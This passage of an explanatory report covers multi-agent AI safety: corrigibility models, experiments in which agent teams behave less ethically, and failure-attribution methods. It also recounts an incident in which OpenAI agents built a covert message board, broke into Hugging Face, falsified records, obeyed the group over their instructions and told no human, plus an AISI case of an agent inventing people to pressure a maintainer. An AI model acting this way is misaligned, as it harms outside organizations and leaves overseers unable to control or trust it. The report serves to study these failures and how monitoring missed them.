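With $\sigma = \beta = 1$, the limit is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait. Now let the two actions be worth an extra 0.15 if both happen. Once the other agent acts, this agent expects its own action to add 0.55, and it acts without asking. If both agents have these beliefs, both acting is an equilibrium.

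The proof assumes that the agents know each other's beliefs, maximize expected payoff, and choose once, at the same time and without communicating. Language-model agents may not choose this way. The theorem shows that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee a corrigible group, but it doesn't show how often real groups fail. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) presented an earlier two-agent model, in which both agents accepted supervision only under some combinations of their beliefs and the person's reliability. In some cases, an agent became more willing to accept supervision as the person became less reliable.

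### Organizations that behave worse than one agent

The experimental evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They gave 12 tasks to groups of agents with assigned roles, and to the same model working alone. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals, such as one for a bank that wants higher profits, in situations where real companies had faced US enforcement action. The other two were software projects. On the consulting tasks, the single agent also received the list of roles, with instructions to simulate a discussion among them.

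With Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point scale of how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Single agents refused more often, but the difference was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also scored single agents higher, giving them an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

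The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics, whereas an agent working alone saw the whole problem. And when some agents raised concerns, others ignored those agents and stopped including them in emails.

The gap varied a lot by model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly closed for the consulting proposals and for a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, but stayed the same for a news recommender. The OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone.

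Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated the software tasks with newer Claude models, using teams of one project manager and eight coders. The sepsis program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. On the news recommender, the same model had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task is weak evidence that the gap will be small on another.

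Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent leaves a problem for someone else. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for the recommender. The model that labeled the behaviors was also given each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

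Code review didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and give the team a written safety specification.

### One tendency in many copies

Much of what people call emergence is more simply explained by a tendency that every copy of a model shares, which becomes easier to notice when many copies run. If four reviewers each miss an error 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss it once in 10,000 runs. Four copies with the same blind spot could all miss it once in ten runs.

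*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents built on the same model can fail together. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that classical results on combining judgments assume independent errors, but language models often share training data. A shared habit is enough to explain why 18 of Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name.

Vaid's experiments support this explanation well. The sentence in the instructions that started the cheating in teams also made lone agents cheat. Vaid also replaced live teammates with a planted file containing a cheat from an earlier run. In one of these experiments, 96% of agents copied the accepted cheat, about the same share as in live teams. A single-agent test could have revealed this tendency if it had included the right file.

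It is hard to know which file to include, because a group can produce entries that no tester would think of writing. Anderson accepts that single-agent tests could in theory bring out the same behavior, but argues that they can't show how a larger group would develop or what it could do. Vaid's planted file shows how an agent reacts to a cheat, but not how often a first cheat appears or how far it spreads.

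### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Replaying the exact text that one member saw would not settle the matter. A model's output depends on its context and some randomness, so a fresh copy with the same text and settings should behave the same way, whatever produced the text. A better experiment would vary whether the other members can respond. It would use the same model, task and role instructions in three versions:

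| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Several copies, each with its own store | How similarly they behave without sharing anything |
| One live component, with entries recorded in other runs | How a component reacts to typical entries |
| The whole group, live | The combined effect, including reactions to each other |

Researchers could use the first two versions to predict the third. Suppose they test the purchasing team's components separately and find that the searcher misreads a price in 5% of runs, the analyst accepts a misread price 90% of the time, and the checker approves the resulting recommendation 80% of the time. If the executor places every approved order, the predicted rate of wrong orders is

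$$0.05 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.036$$

or 3.6%. If the live team's rate is close to that, the members' separate tendencies are enough to explain the failure. If it is 10%, the tests have missed something about the live group. Perhaps the analyst expresses more confidence after reading the searcher's notes, and the checker then approves more readily. Once researchers know this, they can add confident recommendations to the checker's own tests.

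The same approach could clarify the sepsis result. In both of the single-agent versions that Srinivasan and colleagues ran, the agent was responsible for the whole program. A third version could give a single coder one of the eight subtasks and recorded work from the other seven coders. If that coder also ignored signs that the program would harm patients, the narrow assignment would be enough to cause the problem, and testers could find it without running a live team.

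## What happened when OpenAI's agents built their own message board?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI turned a store for software packages into a message board, and hundreds of them used it to organize a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and Wijk and colleagues, from the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research, published an independent investigation. The two accounts match on most of what happened, but they don't establish why so many agents joined in.

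### A note about a missing file

The store was a program called Artifactory, which let agents install software without contacting the public internet. OpenAI had given many agents the same login, which let them write to the store as well as read from it.

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store asking anyone who found it to upload it. The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own. The shared login already let them write to the store, so they didn't have to break into anything.

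By May 26, agents were using information from the notes to help reach the internet, which OpenAI had tried to prevent. A month later, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. Agents sent the store so much traffic that it went down on July 4. OpenAI brought a fresh copy online on July 6, which erased the board. OpenAI also removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the route to administrator access.

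Clearing the store removed the entries but not what the models had learned. Most of the agents in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found rare cases in which agents had used improvised channels and training had reinforced the behavior. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

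### A new board two days later

Testing resumed on July 7, when OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents. Each had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. Some of these tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be used to get the flag.

On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that other agents were using the same store and that it could create folders there. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents read the name and replied by creating folders of their own. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We've found other agents!" A smaller board had started about five hours earlier, but this one soon overtook it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

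By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board, and they had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it and passed. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a grader would read the record of each run and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check. The agents spent the following days trying to fool this grader, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that work. As with the 9-dollar price in the purchasing team's file, later work relied on a false belief. PHASEONE10841 passed the belief on as established fact when it briefed its successor.

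### How the agents organized themselves

Nobody had given the board a scheduler or any rules. The agents first named themselves, often after their tasks, so that others could reply to them. Most of their messages were ordinary conversation. About 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 asked for something, and fewer than 4,000 dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait.

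A new agent started coordinating the others on July 9, about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could work for longer. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent saw a problem with how the group worked: "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." It divided the work of fooling the grader into several projects and sent other agents hundreds of assignments. In its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work to others.

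When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 17% to 48%, and even 17% would be about 200 agents. The coordinator had no formal authority over any of them. Its advantages were that it had run for a long time, had inherited a set of notes and was willing to hand out jobs.

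Other conventions developed in response to practical problems:

- **Mailboxes.** The list of folder names grew so long that agents had trouble finding replies. On July 9 an agent created a folder for messages to itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and this time others copied it. Mailboxes eventually held about 19,500 messages.
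- **Holds and vetoes.** An agent could ask others to leave a shared file alone, or object to a plan before it went ahead.
- **Signed messages.** Anyone could post under any name. On July 13 an agent accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages.

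These rules worked unevenly. In one case, a file that the agents thought important disappeared, and the only agent with permission to replace it didn't respond. A teammate that had a copy looked up how long an agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The unresponsive agent later thanked it. In another case, an agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

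Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing. The group wanted to try experiments that would probably end or ruin the run of whichever agent did them, so recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to "please honor commit". Many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their records by seeing the flag too early and had little to lose. But one agent judged the "sacrifice rational" and agreed even though it had a very large budget left.

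Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. The agents did reach some milestones that probably none of them could have reached alone. But by July 13 they still hadn't found a general way to fool the grader, and it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

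### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents became interested in Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs, which could reveal how the grader worked. On July 10, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got into part of Hugging Face's systems. A second agent repeated the break-in and posted instructions.

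Participation then rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%. The second figure is from Wijk and colleagues and covers the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, though some may have taken part only briefly. About 700 agents took part in all, roughly 95% of them running on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's live systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private code repositories.

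Early on July 12, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

The agents also falsified some records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All the cases found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the imaginary grader, not people.

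### What the agents said about joining

Wijk and colleagues had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Getting credentials or infrastructure for the group | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
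| An assignment or a division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, so small differences mean little.

Many agents noted that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another made the same observation and carried on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

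A few agents held back. One concluded that another agent's activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, using an email account it had reached through a hacked system. A fellow agent vetoed the idea because it would manipulate a person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The group could therefore enforce an ethical limit on its members, but it did so while breaking into a company.

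No agent is known to have told a human. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, and none of them tried. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, or saw no way to do it. Others reported problems to the board instead, as if it were the proper authority. Agents that noticed something wrong could easily tell each other but had no obvious way to tell a person. This matters for anyone who hopes a well-behaved agent in a group will raise the alarm.

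### The warnings OpenAI received

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using the first board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| June 27 | Suspicious scanning inside the research network | Incident responders, after an automatic alert | Linked it to ExploitGym agents using a message board; on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
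| July 4–5 | The store's failure, then evidence that someone had gained administrator access | Incident responders, after another alert | Took the store offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known routes |
| July 16 | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | Unusual account activity connected to the store | Incident responders, after an automatic alert | Began stopping ExploitGym that day and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

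The June 27 alert was the clearest missed opportunity. The responders worked out that agents were communicating through the store and using it to reach other systems. But when the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the board or understand its significance. As in Anthropic's voting experiment, not everyone who needed a decisive fact had it.

This may also explain why the July repair fell short. The repair dealt with how agents had gained administrator access, but agents could still create things in the store that other agents would see, which was all they needed to make the second board.

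Other accounts disagree about how much OpenAI knew. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported that the company discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Anderson wrote that OpenAI had cleared the first board "without detecting it". OpenAI's report suggests both are partly right. Its responders had detected the board in June, but the leaders overseeing the July response didn't know it was there.

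The July 19 alert came six days after the attack had ended, and a different break-in triggered it. By then, agents had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some of them ran on another unreleased model, and they regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the store. Responders had to disable 311 repositories to shut down the messaging.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that analyzing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert alone would not have been enough. In June an alert worked and people understood what had caused it, but they let the run continue. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity after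 the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The June alarm was true, so the rule would have required a pause if the alarm had counted as serious enough.

### A smaller case at the UK's AI Security Institute

Agents running on another company's model also found an unplanned way to cooperate that month. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

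In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve the code.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Like the agent that wrote the first note in OpenAI's store, it couldn't be sure it had any readers. It included instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, which later agents found and used.

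The shared workspace in this case was a public website, so AISI couldn't clear it by rebuilding its own systems. It had to work with GitHub to remove what the agents had left. The case is weaker evidence about groups of agents than OpenAI's case, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

AISI also responded much faster once it noticed the problem. Its security team received an alert about unusual data transfers on July 28, found the malicious code, and ended every run within an hour. But the unauthorized activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI says it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

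### Why did so many agents join?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The evidence about the tasks is strong. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If this counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

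$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This fits the same explanation, since a stuck agent with plenty of time will try more things.

However, a broken task wasn't enough to make an agent join the board. If OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, about 4,400 would have had unsolved tasks, yet only about 1,200 agents used the board. AISI also found that misleading instructions had made its challenge look impossible in some runs, but agents overstepped even in runs where they had what they needed to solve it.

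The missing safeguards probably mattered too. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and the agents had only a basic system prompt. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that customers use. But OpenAI doesn't say whether those tests included a message board shared with hundreds of agents that were already attacking, so the result may not apply to agents in a group.

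Another explanation is that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate. Its models learn to divide up work using an official collaboration tool, and OpenAI believes that they generalized from this to unofficial channels. Anderson emphasizes the related risk that agents trained to take orders from a lead agent may give up their own task for one that a group assigns. Some of the reasoning on the board sounds like this, as when one agent that had been asked to risk its run wrote, "We should obey collective." If training is the main cause, fixing the impossible tasks won't be enough, because agents could build another board whenever they get stuck and have somewhere to write.

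This explanation has less direct evidence. OpenAI's review shows that the habit appeared during training, but the company hasn't published a comparison with a similar model that never learned to collaborate. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training. The AISI case shows that the behavior isn't unique to OpenAI's models. Anderson suspects that Anthropic trains its models in a similar way, but that is unconfirmed.

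Anderson also argues that the board influenced agents that were already inclined to cheat. An agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way around its task, and seeing others go further may have helped it justify doing the same. The sudden rise in participation on July 11 is consistent with this, but either of the two reasons Vaid suggested for the spread of cheating in coding teams could explain it. The board may have made the attack seem acceptable, or it may just have supplied a method that worked.

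The agents' stated reasons suggest that the method mattered more. Nearly all said they hoped to learn about the grader, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. But an agent may not state everything that influenced it, and the one that wrote "peers doing it" was clearly citing the others' behavior to justify its own.

The impossible tasks best explain which agents came to the board, and the board best explains why hundreds of them attacked the same company within hours. Cooperative training may explain why they worked together so readily, but this is the least certain of the three explanations. A researcher could test the board's influence by giving single agents an unsolved task and a copy of the board, and removing the messages about the attack for only some of them. Outsiders can't run this test on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has encrypted it and withdrawn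 it from research use. They could try it with GPT-5.6 Sol, but only about one attacker in twenty ran on that model.

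## How can an outcome be traced to the component that caused it?

A component caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the component acted differently. Researchers have turned this idea into two precise definitions, and which component is to blame in the case of the 90-dollar part depends on the definition used. Automatic methods for finding the component and step responsible for a failure have improved since 2025, but they still miss the exact step in at least half of the failed runs that experts have labeled.

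### Two definitions that disagree

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error. An investigator takes a failed run, replaces one mistaken action with a correct one, and leaves everything before it unchanged. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake was decisive. A run may contain several such mistakes, so the definition picks the earliest:

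$$t_{\text{decisive}} = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \ \text{and}\ Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the original run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with the action at step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The failure is attributed to the component that acted at that step.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for a point of no return, the earliest step after which every feasible continuation fails. In the same notation,

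$$t_{\text{no return}} = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau_{\le t} \oplus \tau') = 1 \ \text{for every feasible}\ \tau'\,\}$$

where $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, and $\tau'$ is a possible way of continuing it.

In the purchase, the decisive error is the searcher's misreading at step 1, because the analyst would not have recommended 1,000 units with the right price in the file. The company could still have avoided the loss after that if the analyst or the checker had opened the supplier's page, or if the executor had asked a person before ordering. The loss became unavoidable only when the executor placed the order, which nobody could cancel. The point of no return is therefore step 4, which puts the blame on the executor.

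The decisive error shows where the problem began, which suggests finding a better way to read prices. The point of no return marks the last chance to stop the problem, so identifying it suggests a hold on irrevocable orders.

The point of no return depends on which continuations count as feasible. If the executor places every approved order, failure becomes inevitable at step 3, and the checker is to blame. If, in addition, neither the analyst nor the checker ever looks beyond the file, failure is inevitable from step 1, and both definitions blame the searcher. Taken literally, "feasible" could include almost any continuation, because a language model gives almost any output some small probability. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering each component's role. When one component invents a fact and a later verifier whose job is to catch inventions misses it, they blame the verifier.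 An investigator who uses their approach needs to know what each component was supposed to do as well as what it did.

The definition of the decisive error is also ambiguous about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues say that later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, let the rest of the run continue from the correction, which may leave later mistakes in place. The difference doesn't matter when a run contains one mistake, but it can change the attribution when there are two.

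### When two mistakes are to blame

Suppose the purchasing team has two searchers, A and B. Both misread the supplier's page and write 9 dollars in the file, A first. The analyst uses the lowest price in the file. If an investigator corrects only one entry, the other still lists 9 dollars and the company still buys 1,000 units. If the investigator then lets the rest of the run proceed, neither entry counts as a decisive error, although the two entries clearly caused the loss. If the investigator also corrects every later action, correcting A's entry means correcting B's too, and A gets all the blame because it wrote first.

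*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that when no single correction can rescue a run, the blame should go to the step whose correction reduces the failure the most. This helps when failure comes in degrees, as in a report with several wrong figures. It doesn't help with the two searchers, because correcting either entry alone doesn't reduce the loss.

Another approach is to divide the blame. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation, gives each participant the average difference it makes. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ components that made mistakes. For any group $S$ of them, let $v(S)$ be 1 if the run fails when only the mistakes of that group remain, and 0 if it succeeds. Component $i$'s share is

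$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

This is equivalent to adding the mistakes one at a time in a random order and recording how often adding $i$'s mistake turns success into failure. With two searchers, the formula for A reduces to

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr]$$

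Now compare the analyst that uses the lowest price with a more careful one, which acts only on a price that both searchers report. In the first case, either false entry suffices for failure. In the other, both are needed:

| Mistakes that remain | Analyst uses the lowest price | Analyst needs both to agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only A's | 1 | 0 |
| Only B's | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
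| **A's share** | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = **½** | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = **½** |

By symmetry, B's share is also ½ in both cases. The scores are identical even though the two cases need different repairs. Making one searcher reliable would have prevented the loss with the careful analyst but not with the other.

An investigator should therefore keep the whole table of outcomes, not just the shares. The number $v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset)$ separates the cases, since it is −1 when either mistake suffices and +1 when both are needed. However, the work of filling in the table grows quickly, from 16 rows for four mistaken components to over a million for twenty.

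### How well automatic methods work

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs of 127 agent systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the responsible component and the decisive step in each run. The researchers then had GPT-4o try to identify both, using different methods. Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the component, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake worked best for finding the step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on the step fell to nearly zero with every method.

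Newer methods do better by reconstructing how information moved between components. EMFA, developed by Liao and colleagues, begins at the step where the failure became visible. It works backward through the steps that supplied information to that one, then forward to mark where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which components repeat the same attempt without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges which of them, if repaired, would have made the run succeed.

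Chen and colleagues built a second expert-labeled benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs. A third collection, TracerTraj, has labels that software produced automatically. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, used it to test a trained network that interprets each step in light of its neighbors and of the component that took it. The results, in percent, are:

| Benchmark | Method | Right component | Right step |
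|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built system | Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| | GPT-4o, whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| | EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Who&When, generated systems | Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| | GPT-4o, whole log at once | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| | EMFA | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| TraceElephant | Agent that searches the full trace | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| | The same, with replay | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| TracerTraj | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.3 | 32.7 |
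| | ASCon | 81.0 | 63.3 |

The TraceElephant methods had access to the correct answer to the task that the system had failed. Without that answer, the agent with replay found the step that caused the failure in 27.6% of runs.

Small gaps between methods on the hand-built part of Who&When mean little because it has only 58 logs. EMFA's lead of 3.45 points over the next-best method there amounts to two logs. EMFA uses fixed rules to assign responsibility, for example between the author of a bad plan and the component that carried it out, so some of its success may come from matching how the benchmark's labelers assigned blame. With three newer models in place of GPT-4o, EMFA became less accurate at identifying the step that caused the failure on both parts of the benchmark.

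ASCon's much higher score comes from an easier test. TracerTraj's pipeline creates some failures by planting a fault in a run. A planted fault has a single known origin, unlike many real failures, and a trained network can learn what planted faults look like.

On Who&When, the method of Wang and colleagues improved accuracy in identifying the responsible step by up to 8.27% over earlier methods, but it also illustrates how hard it is to automate the case of the two searchers. It links an earlier step to a later one only if the later step would not have happened without the earlier one. Applied strictly, this test would link neither A's entry nor B's to the analyst's recommendation, because either entry alone would have produced the same recommendation.

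Even experts often disagree about which steps to blame. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three specialists independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one specialist. In one example, a specialist who expected the system to search the web first would blame a different step from one who thought it could start by writing code.

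According to In and colleagues, there is often no single correct answer, and earlier benchmarks made models look worse than they are. They had models rank the suspicious steps instead, and scored each ranking by how closely it matched the experts' votes, where 1 is perfect. On runs of a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. Models clearly find some of what experts find, but a lot of disagreement remains.

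The specialists' low agreement was also partly due to their instructions, which let them mark as many steps as they liked and didn't say which strategy to treat as correct. Chen and colleagues' annotators had to pick one step and one component per run. Their first independent labels scored 0.64 for steps and 0.72 for components on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A shared definition seems to help annotators agree, though it can also hide real doubt about which component was responsible.

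One practical response is to combine several opinions. The rankings that In and colleagues got by pooling models from different companies were better than those they got by asking one model three times. Pooling attributions across many failures also helps. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods correctly identified which component of the hand-built system was most often at fault. Attributions that are too unreliable to settle a single incident can therefore still help a builder decide which component to improve.

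### What a log of outputs leaves out

Who&When records each component's output but not its input. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer could not reliably tell from the log what went wrong. TraceElephant therefore records each component's full input, including its instructions and the text the scaffold placed in its context, along with the system's design and settings.

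Removing the inputs and the information about the system lowered accuracy from 66% to 54% in identifying the component and from 30% to 17% in identifying the step. Removing only the inputs caused most of the drop, lowering accuracy on the step to 19%.

In the purchase example, an output log would show the analyst's recommendation to buy 1,000 units, but not whether the analyst received a wrong price or received the right one and miscalculated. An investigator can tell which happened by checking the analyst's input. In a shared workspace, the input also shows which entries the retrieval procedure selected, while a copy of the whole file does not.

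Early mistakes are hard to find even with full inputs. In runs of Magentic-One, the hand-built system that both benchmarks use, attribution was right 52% of the time when the decisive step came in the last third of the run, but only 8% of the time when it came in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until something that depends on it fails.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

Both definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which an investigator can sometimes test by experiment. The investigator restores the system to its state just before a suspicious step, substitutes a corrected action, and lets the components continue. TraceElephant includes working copies of its systems for this purpose. Chen and colleagues' agent proposed likely steps from the trace and then tested them by replay, which raised its accuracy in identifying the responsible step from 30.3%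 to 33.3%, or by about seven runs out of 220.

Replay is harder than it sounds because language models don't behave the same way every time. Take the purchasing team again, with the same invented rates: 5% for the searcher's misreading, 90% for the analyst's acceptance and 80% for the checker's approval. An investigator replays the failed run without correcting anything, each time keeping more of the original steps:

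| Steps kept from the failed run | Replays that fail again |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6% |
| The searcher's entry | 72% |
| Also the analyst's recommendation | 80% |
| Also the checker's approval | 100% |

If the investigator restarts from the beginning without fixing anything, the failure disappears in 96% of replays. If the searcher's entry stays in place, 28% of replays succeed by luck. One successful replay after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction worked, so the investigator has to compare many corrected replays with many uncorrected ones from the same point.

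The table also puts the two definitions on one scale. The probability of failure rises most, by 68 points, when the searcher makes its mistake. Failure becomes certain only when the checker approves, because this executor never refuses an order.

The number of replays needed can be large. If a fraction $p_0$ of the uncorrected replays fail and a fraction $p_1$ of the corrected ones do, with $n$ replays of each, the standard error of the difference is

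$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Suppose a correction lowers the failure rate from 72% to 52%. With ten replays of each version, the standard error of the difference is 21 points, so the investigator could easily miss the 20-point effect. With 100 replays of each, the standard error is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect the effect. But testing every step of a 30-step run this way would take 6,000 replays.

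Most methods have a model predict the result of a replay instead of running one. EMFA has a model judge whether a repair would have worked, and Wang and colleagues have a model simulate the outcome of a partly corrected run. This takes much less computation, but it relies on the model's judgment of how the system would behave. FAMAS, an earlier method, reruns the failed task repeatedly and compares the runs. Liao and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs the correct answer to the task.

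An investigator also has to recreate the external services the system used, because the supplier may have changed its page since the purchase, and a replay that reaches step 4 must not place another real order.

### When several components act at once

Who&When, TraceElephant and the benchmark by In and colleagues all assume that exactly one component acts at each step. This assumption suits the purchasing team, whose members take turns, but is much less suited to a code repository or message board, where many agents may read and write at the same time.

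Suppose the analyst reads a price of 9 dollars in the file at 10:00. At 10:01 the searcher notices its mistake and changes the price to 90. At 10:02 the analyst posts its recommendation to buy 1,000 units. In a log sorted by time, the analyst seems to have ignored the correction, but it had not seen the new price. An investigator can avoid this misreading only if the system recorded which version of each entry the analyst had read. Keeping that information is one use of provenance records.

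The word "earliest" in both definitions also becomes unclear. If two agents make mistakes at the same time and neither has seen the other's work, the order of the mistakes in the log is arbitrary. Replay also has to reproduce the timing of the original run. If the analyst reads the file two minutes later than it originally did, it finds the corrected price and the failure doesn't recur.

### Tracing 70,000 messages

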